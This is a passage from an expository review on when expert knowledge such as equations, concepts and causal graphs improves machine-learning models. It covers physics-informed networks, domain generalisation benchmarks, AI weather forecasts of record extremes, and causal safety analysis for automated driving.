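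The true solution is simple, a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the network got this right for slow flows but had an error of almost 100 per cent when β was above 10. On a problem that combined a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93 per cent. The network was large enough to represent the right answers, so they blamed the penalty for making the training problem too hard. Starting with a slow flow and gradually speeding it up, or training on short stretches of time, reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100.

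Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation in *FP64 is All You Need*. Neural-network software usually stores numbers with 32 bits, and they argue that this makes the training algorithm stop too early because it can no longer detect any improvement. With 32 bits, training on the flow problem failed from all 2,000 random starting points. When they switched a failed network to 64 bits and continued training, the error dropped steeply. The switch also removed the failures on three other standard problems. This is good evidence for those four equations, but researchers already knew the correct solutions to them. During the failure phase they describe, the loss is close to zero while the answer is badly wrong, so an engineer who doesn't know the solution can't rely on a low loss.

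McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, point out that ordinary numerical methods solve known equations orders of magnitude faster than physics-informed networks. The networks have had some success at inferring unknown quantities in an equation from measurements, though apparently without outperforming other methods.

McGreivy and Hakim focused mainly on other kinds of learned solver. They found 76 articles on fluids and related problems that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough network with a standard solver set to a much higher accuracy, although the standard solver could also run far faster at a lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient solver when much better ones were available. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines,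 and the standard method did better in seven. They chose mostly well-known articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. It is still a good reason to distrust a reported speed-up until somebody who knows the standard methods has checked it.

### Concepts that people can correct

For a knee X-ray there is no equation to build in, but radiologists have names for what they look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which use such names in two steps. One network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second model predicts the diagnosis from the concepts alone:

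ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires images labelled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis. On knee X-rays, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

A doctor can correct such a model while using it. If the model predicts no bone spur but the doctor sees one, the doctor can change that value, and the second step recalculates the diagnosis. When Koh and colleagues simulated this using the true labels, correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale of arthritis. Each correction changes only the concept the doctor edits. If the model missed the spur because the image was blurred, its joint space value may be wrong for the same reason, but it stays unchanged.

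A concept's value may also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the concept is "bone spur", and the first network outputs 0.95 for patients with severe arthritis and 0.85 for patients with mild arthritis. Both numbers mean "yes", which is correct for every patient, but the second model can learn that anything above 0.9 means severe disease. A radiologist who correctly confirms a spur by setting the value to 1 would then make the model classify mild cases as severe.

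In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. Their model predicted whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5, but the data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no". The model still predicted odd or even well above chance, because its exact probabilities for the two concepts contained information about which digit it was.

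Engineers can prevent leakage by rounding each concept's predicted value to yes or no, but the model then becomes less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues identified such incomplete lists as one of the main causes of leakage. Engineers can ask experts for more concepts, accept a less accurate model, or add an unnamed channel for the remaining information, which at least shows how much of the prediction the named concepts don't explain.

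*Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (D'Elia, 2025) proposes moving from concepts to a causal graph and then to equations. The method is intended for freight terminals, where the concepts would include workload and waiting times. The work is a doctoral proposal and has no results yet. Chaining the steps seems sensible, but leakage would be a problem. If the number for "workload" also encodes the weather, a discovery algorithm may draw arrows from workload that should come from the weather.

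### The model that thought asthma was good for you

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers the risk, which doctors knew to be wrong. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same thing, and nobody could check what else it had learned.

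Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with data on 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of facts. Doctors can view each one as a graph. The model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods in the comparison, and it had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. This time the doctors could see the error, explain it and remove the asthma term without changing the others.

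More test data would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 6 per cent of asthmatics died with intensive care, 15 per cent would have died without it, and 10 per cent of other patients died. A model that predicts a lower risk for asthmatics is right as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. It becomes dangerous when the hospital uses the prediction to send asthmatics home, because this intervention removes the care that lowered their risk.

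Deleting the asthma column before training would be a poor fix, because the model could then attribute the lower risk to anything that goes along with asthma, such as certain breathing sounds, and the error would be harder to find. Removing the term after training is better but still incomplete, because it treats asthma as harmless. The data contain hardly any asthmatics who received ordinary care, so the true effect has to come from doctors or other studies. The doctors recognised this error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, so a readable model gives much less protection against a mistake about a condition that nobody understands.

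### Simulators written by language models

Structure can also be written as a readable program, and language models have made this much easier. A language model can read a description of a system and write a simulator as an ordinary program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Engineers run the program on recorded data, send the errors back to the language model and ask for a corrected version. People can then edit the program themselves, for example by adding a line to a simulator of wolves and rabbits that holds the number of wolves at 3.

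In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of games and some recorded play into programs. A search algorithm then used the programs to plan its moves. The researchers tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the language model couldn't have read about them. In nine of the ten, the method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

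In the same year, Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues used many small programs, each for one regularity, such as what happens when a player touches a ladder. They learned simulators for two Atari video games from short demonstrations, and an agent that planned with these simulators could also handle new levels. Games are an easy case because they have exact rules that can be written as a short program. For real systems, Samuel Holt and colleagues proposed that a language model write the simulator's structure and a separate procedure estimate its parameters from data.

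Finding an unfamiliar law is harder than writing down stated rules. In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues built a test of 239 equation-finding problems, designed so that a language model couldn't just recite a famous formula. The best system found the right equation in 31.5 per cent of them. Newer language models may do much better, but a program that reproduces every recorded case can still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. However, if the program is short enough to read, a reviewer can find the line for such an action and judge whether it makes sense.

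### Is it worth building knowledge in?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building in knowledge has usually been a mistake. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers put their own understanding into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and general methods that used more computation for search and learning overtook these programs. Sutton thinks that the world is too complicated for people to write down, and that researchers should build in only the means of discovering what it contains. On this view, we should expect leakage when people force a network to describe a knee in ten terms.

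Rackauckas and colleagues reply that deep learning itself succeeded through built-in structure. Convolutional networks, for example, treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Later evidence has weakened this example. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images. The convolutional networks did better after training on about a million images, and the transformers did better after training on 300 million. Sutton would predict this result, but it also shows that built-in structure helps until there is enough data to replace it.

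For many systems there will never be enough training data. Philipps and colleagues had 48 measurements of their protein, and no operator will repeatedly black out a power grid to train a model. Sutton's games are unusual because a program can generate practically unlimited data by playing against itself, but this is possible only because people have written down the exact rules. An engineer who wants that much data for a power grid needs a simulator, and the equations in it are expert knowledge.

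The success of language models at writing simulators complicates this reply, because a general method then supplies the structure too. If these models keep improving, people may write fewer equations and spend more time checking those the models produce. That would support Sutton's view of where structure comes from, but it would not remove the need for knowledge from outside the data. In the pneumonia case, more records from the same hospitals and more computation would only have given a model stronger but misleading evidence that asthma protects patients.

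## Does the right structure make a model more reliable when conditions change?

A pneumonia model that rated asthmatics low-risk would fail as soon as a hospital used its ratings to decide treatment. A model that predicted death from all its direct causes, including treatment, would in theory remain accurate when treatment changed. The argument for this is precise, but results on real data often contradict it.

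### Why causes should be safer predictors

Interventions change only the mechanisms they target. The distribution of an outcome Y given its direct causes therefore stays the same, however much those causes or the effects of Y shift. This holds as long as no intervention targets the mechanism that produces Y and no hidden factor affects both Y and its direct causes.

Take a heated water tank. X is the heater's power, Y is the water's temperature and Z is the reading of a thermometer, all as deviations from their usual values. The graph is X → Y → Z, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and

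Y := X + V

Z := Y + W

where V and W are independent normal noise with variances 1 and 0.25. An engineer who estimates the temperature from the heater alone has a mean squared error of 1. The best linear estimate from the thermometer, 0.89Z, has an error of 0.22, and the best estimate from both, 0.2X + 0.8Z, has an error of 0.20. The table shows what happens if the engineer keeps using these estimates after something changes.

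| Change | Error from X | Error from Z | Error from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The heater's power varies more (variance 4) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| The thermometer gets noisier (W has variance 1) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| The thermometer reads backwards (Z := −Y + W) | 1 | 7.33 | 5.96 |
| A cooler replaces the heater (Y := −X + V) | 5 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The backwards thermometer example illustrates the argument for using causal features. Any estimate that gives Z a weight of b has an error of at least b² times the variance of W, so unless b is zero, a bad enough thermometer can make the error arbitrarily large. An engineer who has to be ready for every possible fault in the thermometer must therefore ignore it.

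This protection reduces accuracy when the fault is mild. The thermometer predicts Y better than the heater does until the noise variance reaches about 1.23, nearly five times its original value. When the mechanism of Y itself changes, as it does with the cooler, the causal predictor fails instead.

An expert can also help by saying how large the shift could be. If the engineer knows that the variance of W will never exceed 1, the estimate ½X + ½Z has an error of at most 0.5, which is lower than the worst-case error of any of the three estimates in the table over that range. Several methods apply this principle by keeping unstable features but relying on them less.

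### Invariant risk minimisation and DomainBed

The engineer knew which variable was the cause, but nobody has a list of which pixels in an image are causes. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to learn stable features from several training environments. It uses the same principle as invariant causal prediction, looking for features that allow the same final predictor to be the best one in every environment.

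In practice, IRM minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

where Φ is the network's output, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if making the output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched it 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in the test, a reversal like that of the backwards thermometer. An ordinary network relied on colour and got about 17 per cent of the test images right. IRM got about 67 per cent, fairly close to the 75 per cent possible from shape alone.

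Gains like this mostly did not appear on more natural images. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, published a comparison called DomainBed. It tested every method on seven image datasets, with the same network and the same amount of tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

Later results are similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) gives scores for recognising objects in art, clip art, product pictures and realistic pictures. Ordinary training averaged 60.6 per cent and IRM 58.0. CORAL, which makes the network's features statistically similar across environments without using causal theory, averaged 62.4. In 2022, Nanyang Ye and colleagues sorted such benchmarks into two groups. In one, a new environment mainly brings unfamiliar features, such as a new style of drawing.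 In the other, the correlation between a familiar feature and the label changes, as it did for colour in the digits. Methods that were strong on one kind of shift had limitations on the other, which helps to explain why success with coloured digits was a poor guide to success with clip art.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failure of domain generalization methods to theories that assume many varied training environments, when real data sets have only a few. They point out that with so few environments, a method can discard information that any reliable model would need. Suppose most drawings in the training data show cats and most photographs show dogs. Forcing the network to represent drawings and photographs alike may erase part of the difference between cats and dogs. Combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights during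 training, tends to preserve more information. Vuong and colleagues report that such methods, which were not designed to find causes, have beaten ordinary training by a large margin.

None of this contradicts Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents must contain a causal model, because a benchmark with a few natural environments covers far fewer shifts than the theorem does.

### Sixteen tasks with known features

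IRM could fail because it picks the wrong features, even if causal features are the right ones to use. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt avoided this problem in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) by choosing the features themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each covering several domains, such as different regions. For each task, they judged which features caused the outcome, trained some models on only those features and others on all features, and tested both in a held-out domain.

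The models with all features were more accurate in every task, in both the training domains and the new one. As in the noisy thermometer example, their advantage in the new domain could arise because a feature can lose some of its value and still be useful. More surprisingly, the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others in the new domain. Specialised causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the chosen causes, and causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or selected features that performed no better.

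Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, but their result held when they repeated the analysis with different classifications. A more serious objection is that the tables omit many causes. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes such failures to confounding, and a small example shows how confounding can cause them. Suppose that income is Y := X + H + V, where X is schooling, H is the unrecorded strength of the local economy, and V is noise. House prices are W := H + noise, so they don't affect income here but are correlated with H. Let X, H and V have variance 1 and the noise in W have variance 0.25. Schooling alone predicts income with a mean squared error of 2, and schooling and house prices together with an error of 1.2. In a region where H is 2 units higher on average, the errors are 6 and 1.36. In this example, adding house prices, a non-causal feature, makes the model both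 more accurate and more stable.

This makes the study a weaker test of the invariance argument, which requires all the direct causes. The study is still nearly as useful as practical advice, because most people who work with such tables are missing causes too.

The mechanism that produces the outcome may also have differed between domains. In 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that the most common kind was a change in how the outcome depends on the features. Invariance does not protect against such a change, as the cooler example showed. Natural differences between regions are also seldom as drastic as a thermometer that reads backwards. The 16 tasks are therefore good evidence about ordinary moves between populations, but poor evidence about sabotage, broken sensors or a new policy that reverses an old correlation.

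### When a few new measurements are available

An engineer can often collect a few labelled cases from the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge then helps. Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

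Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ := Y + noise

X₄ := Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1, as do X₁ and X₂. In the new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra amount t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The errors of models trained on the old population follow from these equations.

| Predictors | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
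| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| First cause only | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The model with all four predictors is best until t reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, the best model uses the causes plus the symptom whose mechanism has not changed, so it helps to know which mechanisms will shift as well as which variables are causes.

The last row shows the danger of finding only some of the causes. If the data come from two old populations that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns X₁ and misses X₂. At t = 3, the resulting model's error is eight times that of the model that uses everything. In this example, IRM produces the same model as ordinary training, so it doesn't miss X₂ but offers no protection against a large shift.

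Kostin and colleagues start with one model for each set of features that might be stable. They use half of the new cases to discard models that differ too much from one trained only on new cases, then use the other half to combine and narrow down the rest. If there are enough new cases for the theorem to apply, the result is guaranteed to be no worse, up to a constant factor, than training on the new cases alone. With plenty of old data, the number of new cases needed to choose between two candidate models grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new setting. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably choose between the two with fewer cases.

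In the example, the errors of the four-predictor model and the model with the stable symptom differ by 0.83 at t = 3 and by 0.056 at t = 1. By this rule, choosing the better model takes about 15 times as many new cases after the small shift (t = 1) as after the large one. A wrong choice after the small shift adds little error. It adds much more after a large shift, but a few new cases are then enough to avoid it. In simulations, eight new cases worked markedly better than four for shifts of intermediate size.

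These theorems cover linear regression, and the method needs a list of candidates that includes a good one. Kostin and colleagues also tried the method on the light tunnel and on measurements of ten genes. For the genes, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of predictors, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets.

### Record-breaking weather

A learner can fail even when the mechanism stays the same, if the inputs go beyond the range of the training data. For example, data from the heater at low power don't show whether the water boils at full power. An equation can predict this, provided it still holds at full power.

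Weather forecasting is a good test because physical and learned models forecast the same events. A physics-based model solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A learned model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a neural network to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. GraphCast's training data still contain some expert knowledge, because they come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations.

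*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defined a record as a value more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each point on the map and each time separately.

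Across all weather on land, most of the learned models predicted temperature better than HRES, but HRES was better at nearly every forecast length for record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts were capped near the extremes in their training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute HRES's advantage to physical principles that allow it to extrapolate. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

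Part of the difference, however, comes from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose that in certain weather conditions the temperature reaches 40 degrees one time in five and 32 degrees otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 33.6 degrees, and the learned models in this study are trained to forecast averages. On the days that reach 40, this forecast is 6.4 degrees too low. A constant forecast of 40 degrees would be perfect on those days, and a score that counts only days with record temperatures would leave out its false alarms on the others.

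Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of error for 2022. The table gives their heat-record results for forecasts one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% |
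| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% | 50% |

HRES did best on a score that ignored false alarms. It did worst at longer forecast lengths on a score that penalised false alarms more than misses. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, except that Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. After correcting each model's systematic errors, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length considered.

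This doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues, who also varied the threshold for calling a forecast a record and still found HRES better than GraphCast. But Zhang and colleagues judged the two models against different reconstructions of the weather, and Biegert and colleagues used newer versions of the learned models and a different year. The evidence is unsettled for a forecaster who receives a single number, and the choice depends on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a false warning.

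Most weather services issue probabilities based on an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. When London broke its record in July 2022, the temperature was above every physical forecast, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave the record a substantial probability.

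Wessel and colleagues also tested a simple hybrid model, which added a statistical correction to the physical ensemble at each place, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed 9 to 16 per cent of the records, about as few as the learned ensembles. This was partly because it predicted too many records, as only 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast. For forecasts three days ahead, on a score that penalises both kinds of error, the corrected ensemble improved on the raw one by 14 per cent, WeatherGen by 21 per cent and WeatherNext 2 by 24 per cent.

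The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimates, which contained 795,818 heat records. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, and did worse than the physical ensemble on some scores. They were ahead again when scored against 5,778 weather stations, though they still missed about half of the stations' records, compared with over 60 per cent for the physical ensemble. The study covers one variable in one year, but it is enough to reject the general claim that learned models forecast record heat worse than physical ones.

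### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A local record is a weak test of extrapolation for a network trained on global data. When London first reached forty degrees, such a network's training data already included far hotter days elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because the rainfall resembled earlier extremes in other regions.

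In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test. They removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, and found that it could not accurately forecast storms of category 5, the strongest. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there. It had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. This is the best evidence that such models depend on having comparable events in their training data, because the researchers controlled what that data contained. However, they tested only one older model, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the latest ensembles.

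Newer models forecast the paths of cyclones very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the European Centre's physical ensemble did. But FGN and another learned model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error for these winds stayed below 10 per cent.

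A network that predicts weak cyclone winds may still be able to extrapolate. ERA5, the physical reconstruction that supplied the networks' training examples, itself underestimates these winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the networks' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. However, the networks did reproduce how wind and pressure vary together in the better data, once the researchers accounted for the difference in strength. They seem to have learned part of a storm's structure along with ERA5's error.

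Hybrid models could in principle combine accuracy in normal weather with equations that also hold outside it. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes too small to simulate, such as cloud formation. It was competitive with the best physical and machine-learning forecasts, but its developers state that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations still hold in a warmer climate, but the network was not trained on how clouds form in one. Zhang and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate unprecedented extremes and adding the results to a network's training data. The network could then learn from events that have never happened, but it would also learn any errors in the simulations.

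### Which shifts favour which source

For mild shifts within the range of the training data, statistical learning on all available features is usually the best choice. Results on the tabular tasks and the image benchmarks both support this. Using only causal features in these cases reduces accuracy to protect against changes that may never happen.

Causal knowledge is more useful when somebody may break or reverse the link between the outcome and its effects, for example by replacing a sensor or acting on the model's predictions. But using it requires a nearly complete list of causes, which causal learning methods often fail to provide. Experts may be able to provide one, and they can also say which mechanisms are likely to change. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of data from the old setting is enough to determine which features will stay stable in the new one.

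The case for using experts' equations is strongest when the inputs go beyond all earlier data, as with the cyclones in Sun's experiment. The equations don't necessarily have an advantage when an event is new to only one place, because a learned model's training data, if there is enough of it, may include similar events from elsewhere.

If the mechanism that produces the outcome changes, any model fitted to old data can fail, whether it uses only the outcome's causes or every available variable. An expert who knows what has changed can correct the model immediately. For example, if prey begin to breed half as fast, the expert only has to halve their birth rate in the predator-prey equations. Otherwise, somebody has to measure the outcome again under the new conditions.

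## What does each source let a safety engineer check?

An expert can correct a model after a change only if somebody notices the change. Engineers and approval authorities have to judge how a car will behave before it goes on sale, including in conditions it hasn't been driven in. How much they can check in advance depends on whether the knowledge is in equations, a causal graph or a trained network.

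### A car that has to stop on a slippery road

Suppose a car travelling at speed v has to stop for an obstacle d metres ahead. It needs a deceleration of v²/2d, and its tyres can provide at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The car can therefore stop in time if

v² ≤ 2μgd

If d is 40 metres and μ is at least 0.4, this holds for every speed up to about 64 km/h. One line of algebra covers all those combinations of speed and friction, which no number of test drives could do. Engineers can also test the parts separately, for example by measuring μ on a wet track.

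However, the equation assumes a level road and brakes that respond at once. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, a car that brakes at 64 km/h with a μ of 0.4 needs about 46 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The algebra is still correct, so a reviewer has to think of slopes to find the problem.

In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) model low friction with a causal graph. Weather and temperature affect friction, which affects how much of the car's braking and steering ability a situation demands. A reviewer can challenge each arrow and each missing arrow, although the arrows alone aren't enough to calculate a stopping distance. If the graph has no direct arrow from rain to braking, the car should brake as well in rain as in dry weather on roads with equal friction. If rain also wets the brake discs, recorded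 data will contradict this prediction and show where an arrow is missing. However, the test requires measuring friction, which Ullrich and colleagues mention is hard to observe in a moving car.

Koopmann and colleagues also derive safety rules from the graph. One example forbids automated driving when at least 10 millimetres of rain falls per hour and the temperature is 0 °C or below. They contrast this with a rule to stay 5 metres away from other road users, which also lowers the average danger but doesn't help a car that skids on an empty icy road. The weather rule has a gap too, because it permits driving on a clear, freezing night after a wet afternoon. A reader can find this gap quickly because the rule is written down.

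Suppose a neural network turns camera images and the car's speed directly into brake commands. Engineers can look for structure in its activations, or train it to predict named concepts such as "ice" that a person can correct, but both methods have the weaknesses described earlier. They can also prove some narrow properties. For certain network designs, control engineers have bounded how much the output can change when pixel values change slightly. Engineers can't use such a bound to check braking on icy roads, because nobody can define an icy road as a range of pixel values.

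Engineers can still test the network's behaviour. If a car drives n miles without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. A million faultless miles support a limit of about 3 failures per million miles. If only 1 per cent of those miles were icy, the limit for icy roads is about 3 failures per 10,000 miles. These limits hold only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them.

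### Causal networks in driving safety

The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a component that stops working. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a working system meets conditions it handles badly, such as a camera facing a low sun. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should identify and analyse these "triggering conditions". The standard provides a starting list and recommends several methods, including cause trees and statistics on how often the conditions occur. But it has no concrete method for finding conditions that nobody has thought of, according to Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*.

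ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Manufacturers who follow it are expected to argue, with evidence, that such a component is safe enough. None of the three documents requires causal graphs. The EU's AI Act mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a high-risk system when it leaves predetermined boundaries, but it leaves most of the details about cars to separate vehicle legislation.

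A cause tree is adapted from the fault tree, which traces a failure back through AND and OR gates to basic events. Engineers usually assume that these events are independent. Under that assumption, if two sensors each miss one object in a thousand, both miss the same object one time in a million. But a single cause, such as dense traffic, may affect both sensors.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) replace the tree with a causal Bayesian network, another name for a causal graphical model, in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. They prefer that experts draw the graph and that the probabilities be learned from data, because experts' estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. In their example, dense traffic hides objects from a car's first sensor and makes its second sensor less accurate. The car is 9.6 times as likely to miss an object in dense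 traffic as in light traffic. The effect on the second sensor alone accounts for 82 per cent of the increase, and the effect on the first alone accounts for 2 per cent. The rest arises only when both sensors are affected. An engineer who wants to reduce misses in dense traffic should therefore work on the second sensor.

The fault tree for the same system implied that there would be no misses without dense traffic, but in the causal network, removing dense traffic reduced misses only by a factor of 3.6. The tree was wrong mainly because it treated causes as deterministic. Its assumption that the sensors' errors were independent mattered little by itself. According to the network's probabilities, both sensors miss the same object about 1.9 times in 10,000, compared with 1.8 times if their errors were independent.

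In a second example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera system misses 4.8 per cent of objects in bright scenes and 5.3 per cent in moderately lit ones. Bright scenes have the lower rate because most of them are sunny, and the system does better in sun than in rain or snow. With the same mix of weather throughout, it would miss 5.9 per cent of objects in bright light and 5.1 per cent in moderate light. An engineer who looked only at the first two rates might use software to brighten every picture. Doing so raised the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting the pictures towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39 per cent.

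All these numbers are invented, and the differences in the camera example are small, so the paper demonstrates a way of reasoning but doesn't show a benefit in real cars. The graph is also based on the questionable assumption that brightening a picture in software is equivalent to putting more light on the object, although software can't restore detail that the camera didn't record in the dark.

Adee and colleagues used real recordings from laser scanners on a car. Two experts drew a graph of what makes the system miss vehicles, such as other objects in the way, reflections and vehicles only partly in view. The researchers learned the graph's probabilities from most of the data, then searched the rest for scenes with too many improbable records. On average, 3.7 per cent of the test scenes stood out, few enough for the experts to examine each one and suggest causes they had overlooked. The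 researchers then added an arrow to the graph for a suggested cause and checked whether fewer scenes stood out.

| Change to the graph | Change in unusual scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of a vehicle is hidden | −49.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
| A vehicle's activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | rejected |
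| City or motorway affects misses | −4.2% | inconclusive |

The last result is inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities. The procedure is useful because people can propose a cause that the data does not yet include. However, it tests only whether the new graph fits better, and traffic density might be a proxy for a third variable that nobody recorded. Adee and colleagues also concede that the graph may still be incomplete after any number of rounds.

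### Checks while the car is driving

Since no list of conditions is complete, Ullrich and colleagues want to keep checking an AI system while it is in use. They define two properties that engineers would specify in advance and monitor on the road. Both compare P(Y|X), the probabilities of the system's outputs given its inputs, under different circumstances.

A system has circumstance robustness if P(Y|X) stays the same for all values of named factors within stated ranges. For example, light fog that slightly weakens a laser scanner's signal should not change how the system predicts other vehicles' movements. To apply this definition, developers must write down which disturbances they have allowed for and how large those disturbances can be. But a system that always gave the same output would pass, so engineers still have to measure accuracy.

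Circumstance sensitivity covers factors to which the system must react, such as a heavier load or a small change in the behaviour of a child on the pavement. If such a factor changes by an amount δ that exceeds a threshold τ, the change in P(Y|X) has to satisfy

(α − ε)δ/τ < D < (α + ε)δ/τ

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The engineer chooses α and ε, and could apply this to a black box by varying one circumstance and comparing the outputs.

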